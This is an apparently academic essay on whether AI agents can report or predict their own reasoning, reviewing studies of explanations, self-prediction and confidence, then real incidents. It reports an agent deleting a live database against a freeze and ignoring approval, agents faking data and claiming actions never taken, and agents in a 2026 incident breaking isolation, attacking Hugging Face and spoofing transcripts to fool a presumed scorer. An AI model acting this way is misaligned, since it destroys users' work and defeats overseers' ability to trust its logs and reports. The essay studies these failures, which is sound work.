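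The choice of altered cases matters a lot. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the explanation doesn't help, because the observer has to know what the model believes about dollar bills. The researchers avoided this problem by using existing sets of records, such as descriptions of patients who might have heart disease and employees who might leave their jobs. In most of these sets, the altered case was another record that differed in at most two facts, such as the patient's age. A seventh set consisted of dilemmas about whether a vehicle should swerve.

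The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five models acting as observers. On average, every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which closed 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the gap. The smallest model had the lowest score, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Part of the remaining gap exists because a model may answer the same question differently on another occasion. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues calculated how well an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer could predict its answers. Such an observer would have closed 78 per cent of the gap for one model and 91 per cent for the other, while the explanations closed about 35 per cent for each.

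Part of the benefit came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a change too often. When a model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a different one in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without the explanation and 12 to 20 per cent with it. The two most accurate observers gained only about five points, or roughly a quarter of the remaining gap, compared with 11 or 12 points, or roughly a third, for the other three. An engineer who already knows the agent well may therefore learn less from its explanations than these averages suggest.

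These results are good evidence that an answer can pass the second test of usefulness, predicting the next piece of work. Mayne and colleagues also treat their score as a measure of faithfulness, which belongs to the first test, but an explanation can predict behaviour without being faithful. For example, if messages about a slow database and comments recommending a higher time limit usually appeared in the same jobs, the agent's explanation about the database would predict its behaviour well even if it always acted on the comment. Changing only one or two facts at a time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The tasks were also short descriptions with two possible answers, which are very different from an hour of work at a command line.

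It isn't clear whether explanations written after an answer serve this purpose better than the reasoning a model writes beforehand. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, while GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. A short explanation written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while a chain of thought raised it by 18 to 24. That result favors reading the log over interviewing the agent. But Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user helped observers more than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

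The difference may come from the tasks. Reasoning about a passage shows how the model reads it, which is useful for the next question about that passage. For a patient's record, an observer mostly needs to know which facts affected the model's answer, and a short explanation is more likely to name them directly.

### Could another model have written the explanation?

Mayne and colleagues also ran the third test, a comparison with outside readers. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and measured how much of the gap the replacement closed. The figures are averages for the top three models in each family.

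| Model family | Gap closed by its own explanations | Gap closed by other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, by about two to four points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They note that the advantage holds even for the Gemma models, which do no separate reasoning that their explanations could draw on.

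The substitutes were between 88 and 95 per cent as helpful as the originals, even though the models that wrote them had no information about the original model except its answer. Most of what the observers gained was a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. Hong and Roth found a larger difference in the same direction. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of other models' answers.

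Even the small advantage is open to doubt. The substitute models were explaining their own answers, not trying to work out another model's reasons, and an outside reader who did try might reduce the advantage. The comparison also excluded models from the same family, so the advantage could merely reflect a model's resemblance to itself.

### What would have had to be different?

The engineer can also let the agent choose the change, by asking for the smallest difference that would have led it to leave the time limit alone. A correct answer would be very useful because it would identify the decisive cue. Researchers call such an answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

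In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested answers to hypothetical questions on problems small enough to check completely. In one, a model had to say whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers asked the model about all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked it to change each person's details so that it would have given the other answer, and checked the result in a new session.

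When the researchers asked only for a change that would work, the seven models nearly always succeeded. On the income problem, 97 per cent of their changes reversed the answer. But they usually changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three sets of problems, but overshot by an average of 16 per cent of the possible range for incomes, 42 per cent for house prices and 50 per cent for heart disease. When it had to turn a house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46 per cent of cases it chose the largest house available. Similarly, an agent might say that it would have left the time limit alone if the checkout page had been working perfectly, which is true but reveals nothing about the decision.

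The models did badly when the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer. On the income problem, only 36 per cent of their changes did so. Across all three sets, they found the smallest possible change about 15 per cent of the time. An interviewer would probably ask for the smallest change, because large ones are so uninformative, and would then usually get a false statement about what the decision depended on. These results bear on the first test because they concern the reasons for a particular answer.

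Mayne and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's decisions were fairly stable, and 91 per cent of its failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. The arithmetic was not too hard either, since o3 always picked the nearest of several alternatives when that was the whole task. They read 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that it compared the sizes of the changes correctly but never considered what its own answer would be. It seemed to treat the question as being about another model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

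The models in that study are now old, but the more capable ones did no better than the others, so there is no strong reason to expect newer models to be free of the problem. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) similarly found that models sometimes struggled to produce counterfactual explanations, and that when they did produce them, their predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning.

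### Asking a model to predict itself

The simplest hypothetical question describes a changed case and asks the agent what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that models can answer such questions. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter or whether it would favour wealth. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately to see how the model actually answered.

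Before being trained to predict their own behaviour, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples to predict it. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, which is generally more capable, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. More training examples did not close the gap.

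This looks like a clear pass on the third test, because the outside model had the same information and did worse. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the property. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would be privileged access but don't count it as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states. Lindsey likewise thinks that models have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but that these results don't show explicit awareness of how they process information. The distinction needn't matter to an engineer, because an agent that silently ran through the altered case and reported the outcome would be giving the answer the engineer wanted.

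A model can predict only a limited amount of its own behaviour in this way. Binder and colleagues found that even trained models could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Their advantage over other models also disappeared when they had to predict whether they would change an answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", which is closer to what an interviewer wants to know. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. Unless the developer has trained the checkout agent to predict itself, it is better compared to the models before training, which did little better than guessing.

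Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) question this comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, arguing that a model's resemblance to itself could also explain the advantage. They asked 21 models which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word was a better continuation, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After accounting for how similar two models were, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. This casts doubt on the advantage, but it is not a failed replication, because they did not train the models to predict themselves.

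The broadest test so far gave the least encouraging results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, in many situations and measured how often the models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a policy. They then asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

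When the prompt only described the situation, the correlation between a model's answers about what it would do and its actual behaviour was 0.04. Showing the model the exact questions from the evaluation raised the correlation to 0.24. Showing it the same questions but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.28, and the average of other models' answers about themselves gave 0.35. A model's answers fitted its own behaviour hardly any better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Newer and larger models showed no clear improvement.

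Asking about the model itself did change the answers in one way, making them more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. If the engineer wants to know whether the agent would tamper with an automatic check, asking what AI agents in general would do in that position may be better.

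The evidence is thinner for long tasks. In evaluations with many steps, the models had to predict the whole interaction from only its opening. In two evaluations where agents had to follow a policy, models did slightly better when asked about themselves than about agents in general, though other models' answers did about as well. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict their own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had. The models learned to predict the behaviour they were trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave.

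These results weaken the case for asking agents about their habits. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could report the weights behind their choices quite well, but the researchers had just trained those few simple preferences into them. A question like "How often do you change settings before finding the cause?" is much closer to what Blandfort and Pawar asked, and an agent's answer may describe agents in general.

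### Averages and the decision under review

A model's explanations can help observers predict its behaviour even though models predict themselves badly. An explanation of one decision usually names some facts about that case, which an observer can use to predict similar cases. A model asked about its own tendencies, by contrast, has to sum up its behaviour across many cases, most of which it has never seen. The engineer would therefore do better to ask the agent for its reason and make the prediction from that than to ask the agent to predict.

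Explanations that help on average can still be wrong about the decision the engineer is reviewing. In the constructed example, the observer went from 70 correct predictions to 79. The explanations might have corrected 15 wrong predictions and spoiled six right ones, leaving 21 wrong. Hong and Roth describe an observer that correctly predicted a model would name El Temür as a killer, but changed its prediction to no answer at all after reading the model's chain of thought.

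In one of the vehicle dilemmas, four men would die if the vehicle went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

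Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. These figures may be somewhat too high, since some of those observers might have predicted wrongly without the explanation. But on the vehicle dilemmas, some models' explanations made observers' predictions less accurate even on average. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the NSG was −30 per cent.

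So even if an agent's explanations usually close a third of the gap, the engineer has to rerun the job to tell whether the one about the slow database is misleading.

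## Asking an AI agent what a novice would miss

Interviewers sometimes ask experts what a beginner would have got wrong. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) includes this question in the knowledge audit. After the expert describes a real example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies mattered, and then what errors a less experienced person might have made in the same situation.

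Asking what a novice would miss is useful because experts stop noticing what they do well. A fire commander who has watched smoke for twenty years may not think of it as a skill, but comparing himself with a recruit makes him describe a difference between them. Often the recruit sees the same cue but doesn't know what it means. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, novices learn to recognise cues in training but sometimes struggle to interpret subtle ones under uncertainty and time pressure.

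Three of the audit questions Hoffman prints illustrate what the contrast with a novice can reveal. The answers below come from experts in other interviews, but they fit the questions well.

- Are there ways of working smart that you have found especially useful? The forecaster's rule about the tenth floor is one. A beginner who followed the official procedures would not have had it.
- Have the data ever pointed one way and your own judgment another? The tanker chief trusted the smoke over the dispatcher's address, which a new officer might not have done.
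- Have you noticed something that others did not catch, and were you right? The neonatal nurses suspected infections before the blood test. A new nurse might have waited for it.

People can answer such questions from memory, because they were once beginners and have usually worked with beginners. An agent has no such memories, but its training data probably included a lot of writing about beginners.

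### Three ways to arrive at the same answer

Suppose the engineer asks the checkout agent what a novice would have missed, and it says a novice would have restarted the service and assumed the problem was solved. The agent could be repeating published accounts of beginners' mistakes. It could be simulating a beginner by working out where someone who knew less would go wrong on this job. Or it could be reporting what its own success depended on, which in this case was testing the page again after the restart. Only the last is evidence about the agent's work, though any of the three might help train a junior engineer.

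The engineer can tell them apart by putting the same question to two outside readers, one with only the task description and one with the full log. If the reader without the log also mentions the restart, the answer required no knowledge of this job and is probably a stock one. If only the reader with the log mentions it, the answer is specific to the job, but the engineer could have got it from the log without asking the agent. If only the agent mentions it, the agent may be reporting something about its own work, or it may be wrong.

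As with the fire chief and the stranger who both name the smoke, agreement doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. The engineer therefore also needs to restore the session, stop the agent from testing the page again, and see whether the job fails. What a beginner finds difficult may have little to do with what the agent relied on. A novice might not know the command that restarts the service, but nearly any current model does, so knowing it is unlikely to be what set this agent's work apart.

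### Simulating a beginner

Simulated beginners could help app designers with cognitive walkthroughs, in which someone thinks aloud while trying to complete tasks in an unfamiliar interface, so that the designers can find out where new users get stuck. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared ten people with two older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks in a language-learning app and six in a travel-booking app. Five people, five runs of GPT-4 and three runs of Gemini tried each app.

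| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps in completed tasks | 10.37 | 7.56 | 7.50 |
| Average number of confusing points mentioned | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The models were poor stand-ins for new users because they were too good at using the apps. The human participants identified ten different points of confusion, while all 16 model runs together found three. One participant looking for a lesson on food and drink saw two plausible menus and said she wasn't sure what to do. A model saw the same two menus, ranked them and picked one, without mentioning that the choice might confuse anybody.

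People also explored several options just to see what was there, and sometimes misremembered where they had seen a feature. The models did not misremember, because they had the full history of earlier screens in their context. The prompt may have contributed too. Zhong and colleagues had told the models to list the possible actions, rate them and choose one, because without that instruction the models had navigated more or less at random.

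In a second study, they asked the models directly to rate how confusing each screen was as they went through the app. This worked much better. The researchers measured the improvement with an odds ratio. If people found a share *p*₁ of the screens that the model flagged confusing, and a share *p*₀ of the screens that it did not flag, then

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

An odds ratio of 1 means that the model's flags carry no information. GPT-4's three runs scored between 5.45 and 7.50. Gemini's scored between 2.22 and 5.48 according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives 4.72 as the highest score. Zhong and colleagues say that people were 5.45 to 7.5 times more likely to find a screen confusing if GPT-4 had flagged it, but this overstates the effect because the scores are odds ratios. If people found 10 per cent of the unflagged screens confusing, an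 odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they found about 38 per cent of the flagged ones confusing, which is nearly four times the share.

When the models saw single screens without having gone through the app, the ratios fell to between 1.30 and 2.19, and only one run of each model did significantly better than chance. So while the record of the work is in the model's context, an interviewer should ask where a beginner would struggle rather than wait for the model to mention it. The figures are rough, because the study had only ten participants, most of them aged 18 to 23, and the researchers built the tasks around likely trouble spots.

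*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models judging how hard exam questions were for students could not effectively suppress their own knowledge to simulate a struggling student. Larger models did not reliably match the students better, and the models tended to agree with one another while differing systematically from the students. The researchers gave the models no examples of real students' errors, which might have helped. Still, the result is a reason for caution when using models as outside readers, because several models can agree about what a novice would miss and all be wrong.

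### Do models know their own habits?

To report what its success depended on, an agent needs to know something about how it works. The best evidence that models have such knowledge still comes from trained habits. In Betley and colleagues' *Tell me about yourself* (2025), models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. Lindsey describes a follow-up by Wang and colleagues in which the training could only produce a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's activations. The model could still report the habit, which Lindsey takes as a sign that the reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

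In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on material known to make models behave harmfully in general, then on material known to reverse this. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first training than before it or after the second, although the researchers showed them no examples of their own behaviour. This is encouraging because the ratings followed the behaviour in both directions. But a model that has become generally hostile might also describe itself in hostile terms without drawing on any information about its own behaviour.

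An agent may know its habits without knowing whether they made a job succeed. It might truthfully say that it is cautious about changing settings, when caution made no difference to the checkout page. Models are also worse at describing their ordinary tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do in other situations. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.19. When a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, made the predictions from the same records, the correlation was 0.28. Where such a record exists, the engineer may do better to give it to an outside reader than to ask the agent about it.

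### Forecasting success

An agent that understood what its success depended on should have some idea of when it will fail. Researchers can test this by asking it for the probability that it will complete a task. One thing to check is whether the forecasts are too high on average. Another is whether the agent gives higher forecasts to the tasks it completes than to those it fails, which researchers measure with a statistic called AUROC. If *c*₊ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and *c*₋ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure, then

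AUROC = P(*c*₊ > *c*₋) + ½ P(*c*₊ = *c*₋)

so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can be far too confident and still score well on this, as long as it is less confident about the tasks it fails.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine paid tasks in turn, and saw the results of those they accepted. Each task was chosen to give the model a 50 per cent chance of success. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more tasks, but all still predicted success more than half the time.

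They then gave ten models 499 software repairs that each took many steps, and asked for a new forecast after every tool call. Learning more about the problem didn't always make a model a better judge. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

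In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. For each finished repair, a fresh copy of the same model inspected the code and estimated the probability that the repair was correct.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
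| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts made before the work, using only the task and the existing code, were if anything slightly better at separating successes from failures. The differences are too small to be sure of, but seeing the solution did not noticeably help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the model more confident and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. An agent explaining what a novice would have missed may have the same problem, because it has already finished the job and may assume that its own steps were the right ones.

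Fresh copies made these forecasts and were close to being outside readers, so the results don't show what the agent that did the work could have reported. Barkan and colleagues did question the model doing the work, and it was overconfident too.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success at every step, and rewarded it based on the outcome of the whole attempt. In live tests in a simulated environment, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

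The model had learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. To explain what a novice would miss on a particular job, an agent needs the second ability. It may be able to predict that it will struggle with checkout failures without being able to identify what it did right this time.

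Hathidara also compared the trained model's forecasts on recorded attempts with those of a simple rule that used only the step number and the length of the output. The rule did better in two of three environments. A forecast can therefore look like self-knowledge when it mostly reflects how long the agent has been working.

### Replacing the novice with a weaker model

The engineer could instead ask, "What would a weaker model, or one without this tool or instruction, get wrong here?" The advantage is that the engineer can check the answer. Finding ten junior engineers who have never seen the checkout page is slow and expensive, but the engineer can run a weaker model on the same job ten times in an afternoon. Asking the agent to predict what would happen without the tool or instruction comes closest to what the engineer wants to know, because removing one thing from the agent's setup shows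 whether its success depended on it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the wording might help. Blandfort and Pawar got better answers by asking models which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour (a correlation of 0.22) than by asking how often they would show it themselves (0.04). They suggest that comparisons may be easier to judge and spare the model from saying something unflattering about itself. The question about a novice is also a comparison, and it attributes the failure to another model.

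Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate made forecasts less overconfident, lowering the average by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a faulty one-line repair an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 per cent, because it noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new field. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the forecasts fell by about the same amount whether the repair worked or not, so the new wording made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling good repairs from bad ones. Asking what a weaker model would get wrong could similarly produce a longer list of faults that is no more accurate.

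A more serious difficulty is that the agent may not know how a weaker model differs from it. Blandfort and Pawar found that when the largest models predicted their own behaviour, the predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about equally well. An agent with only a general idea of how AI systems behave can say something sensible about a weaker model, but not about how the two differ. It may repeat stock remarks about weaker models skipping steps or inventing facts, just as it might repeat stock remarks about beginners. A weaker model also differs from the agent in many ways, so even a correct prediction would not show which differences mattered.

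None of these studies used this wording, so it needs its own trial. A researcher could collect jobs that the agent completed and put the novice question and the new question to separate copies of the agent, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. An outside reader with the same log would also answer both questions. The researcher would then run the weaker model on each job, and the agent itself without the tool or instruction, and count how often they failed in the way each respondent had predicted. The researcher would also keep the jobs on which the weaker model succeeds, because otherwise a respondent that always predicts failure would look better than it is.

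## Timelines and agents' accounts in real cases

"Take me through what happened" is probably the easiest interview question to check, because an engineer can compare the answer with the log. Several real incidents allow some comparison, although nobody involved used a critical decision interview. In the most famous incident, a user demanded an explanation from an agent that had just deleted his database. Investigators in the most thoroughly examined case worked from logs and don't report questioning any of the agents.

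### The Replit agent's confession

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr's own account, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

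Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when database queries came back empty, and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. "I destroyed months of work in seconds," it added. It also told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin got the data back anyway. According to the blogger Vanlightly, he did so by performing the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Dhaka Stream quotes him as saying that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

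The agent's statements differ a lot in how far anyone can check them.

| What the agent said | What it can be checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the database during the freeze, without permission | Lemkin's instructions and Masad's statement | True |
| Its queries had come back empty | The log of its commands and their results | Easy to check for anyone who has the log |
| It panicked | Its written reasoning, at best | Unknown |
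| It destroyed months of work | The nine days Lemkin had spent on the app, and the recovered data | Apparently exaggerated |
| Rollback was impossible | Trying it | False |

The agent's true statements are weaker evidence of its recall than they seem, because Lemkin's question supplied the facts. He had already discovered the deletion when he asked, according to Tom's Hardware, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" An agent with no memory of the events could have agreed to the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. If he had asked it to list everything it had done since the freeze began, it would have had to supply the events itself, and each one would have tested the accuracy of its account.

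The empty queries are the most useful part of the confession, because Lemkin's question did not mention them. They may have prompted the deletion. An engineer could look them up in the log and then ask what the agent took an empty result to mean. It might have thought that the data was already gone, or that it was looking at a test database, and each would need a different fix. "Panicked" doesn't distinguish between them, although SaaStr repeats the word in its list of causes. Allspaw and colleagues' advice to ask "how" and avoid "why" would have helped.

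SaaStr describes the false statement about rollback as deception. Lemkin had some reason to suspect this because, according to the AI Incident Database, the agent had also produced fake data and invented test results. But SaaStr also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so it may have guessed. The question also differed from the others because it concerned what Replit's platform could do rather than what the agent had done, and it would have been better to ask someone who knew the platform.

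Lemkin could have asked the agent how it knew that rollback was impossible, as the fireground interviewers would have done. To support its claim, the agent would have had to point to a document it had read or an attempt that had failed, and its log presumably contained neither. Lemkin drew much the same lesson, telling Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's claims.

Repairing the damage can also destroy evidence. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback feature reverts "AI conversation context" as well as database changes. An agent questioned after such a rollback may have nothing about the deletion in its context, and might sincerely deny it. Anyone planning to interview an agent after an incident should therefore save a copy of the session before fixing anything.

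### Accounts of things that never happened

The Replit agent did delete a database, but in AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given. In a new conversation with no history, the blog's author asked it to revisit its supposed earlier advice that a start-up should hire a giraffe as chief executive.

This is a joke, but it works as a control experiment. If a model will apologise for an event that never happened, an apology is not evidence that it has any information about the event. The author concludes that the model is only improvising on whatever the user has just said. That is true of the giraffe but not of every case, because an agent questioned in its original session can read what it did. The Replit agent could have got its account of the empty queries that way. To find out how much of the confession depended on the log, someone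 could have put Lemkin's question to a second copy of the agent that had deleted nothing, then discounted whatever both copies said as evidence about the incident.

Follow-up questions don't necessarily expose an invented account. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model. The model often claimed to have done things it couldn't have, such as running code when it had no tool for that. In one conversation, it gave a user a number it said was prime and claimed to have generated and tested it with a program. When the user replied that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. The user then asked for the original number, and the model said it was lost.

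One possible cause that Transluce discussed is that the model could not read its own reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to guess how it had arrived at its answers. Every follow-up question got a more detailed story. Ericsson and Simon thought that specific details were a sign of real memory if they fitted the other evidence. A person would find it hard to invent such details on the spot, but a language model can do so easily, so with models only the fit with other evidence is useful. In this case, no questioning was needed to establish that there was no program, because the model had no way to run one.

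### An investigation that relied on logs

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

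The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw chains of thought. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They don't report interviewing any of the agents, and they couldn't have interviewed most of them, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to research after the incident. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could use, but they used it to analyse the logs.

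The log, normally the standard for judging an agent's account, was not fully reliable here. Many agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and it came back immediately.

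All the falsified entries they found were obvious, small-scale tests. They caution that subtler ones would have been harder to find, and know their search missed at least one case. They found no sign that an agent had managed to rewrite an earlier part of its transcript.

The agents' written reasoning helped reveal the false entries. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, the agent noted in its chain of thought that the spoof had worked. The agents generally seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Investigators tend to trust the record of what an agent did and doubt what it wrote about it, but here the writing helped expose problems in the record. Interviewers therefore have a reason to ask an agent whether anything in its log is not what it appears to be. An agent that wanted to deceive a scorer might also lie to an interviewer,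 but the question takes little time to ask, and a yes would be easy to follow up.

### Gaps, times and false beliefs

Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the isolated computing environment an agent worked in sometimes reset itself. A reset erased recent entries from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, so an agent interviewed afterwards would have had the same gap as its log. The message board still contained anything the agent had posted during the erased period, so the investigators could check the transcripts against it. They had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found only the agent that was probably or clearly responsible, and for the last one it found nothing.

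The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the clock, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If the agent saw the time *t*₀ at step *n*₀ and *t*₁ at step *n*₁, then the estimated time of a step *n* between them is

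*t* = *t*₀ + (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × (*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*₁ − *n*₀)

If an agent saw that it was 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, it probably reached step 120 at about 14:10. The investigators tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. For steps whose times are unknown, the typical error is probably somewhat larger than 12 seconds, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easiest.

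The agent is in the same position as the investigators, since it has only the times that appear in its context. If it says that a step took ten minutes, it probably inferred this from the text. As with fire officers, the relative order of events is often enough.

The investigators also made mistakes because they read the logs without anyone to ask. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. A single question to a restored copy of almost any participant might have cleared this up much sooner. Hospital staff and software engineers use private shorthand too, and finding out what it means is one of the most dependable uses of an interview.

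The agents believed that a scorer read transcripts, but OpenAI apparently used no such scorer. An agent that said "I wanted to find out how the scorer worked" could therefore have reported its reason accurately while misleading an interviewer into thinking the scorer existed.

The agent that started the main message board misunderstood its own role. Its chain of thought shows it believed that many agents had discovered at the same time how to exchange messages, and it apparently didn't realise how far it had inspired them. An interviewer who questioned only this agent would have greatly underestimated its part in the incident. Allspaw and colleagues' advice against merging accounts also applies to groups of agents.

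Early reports of the incident also gave a different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an attempt to steal the task solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. They had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because the two motives were hard to separate and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

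### When the reader of the log is also a model

Nobody could have read all this text in six days, so the investigators left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which the investigators could only partly check. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

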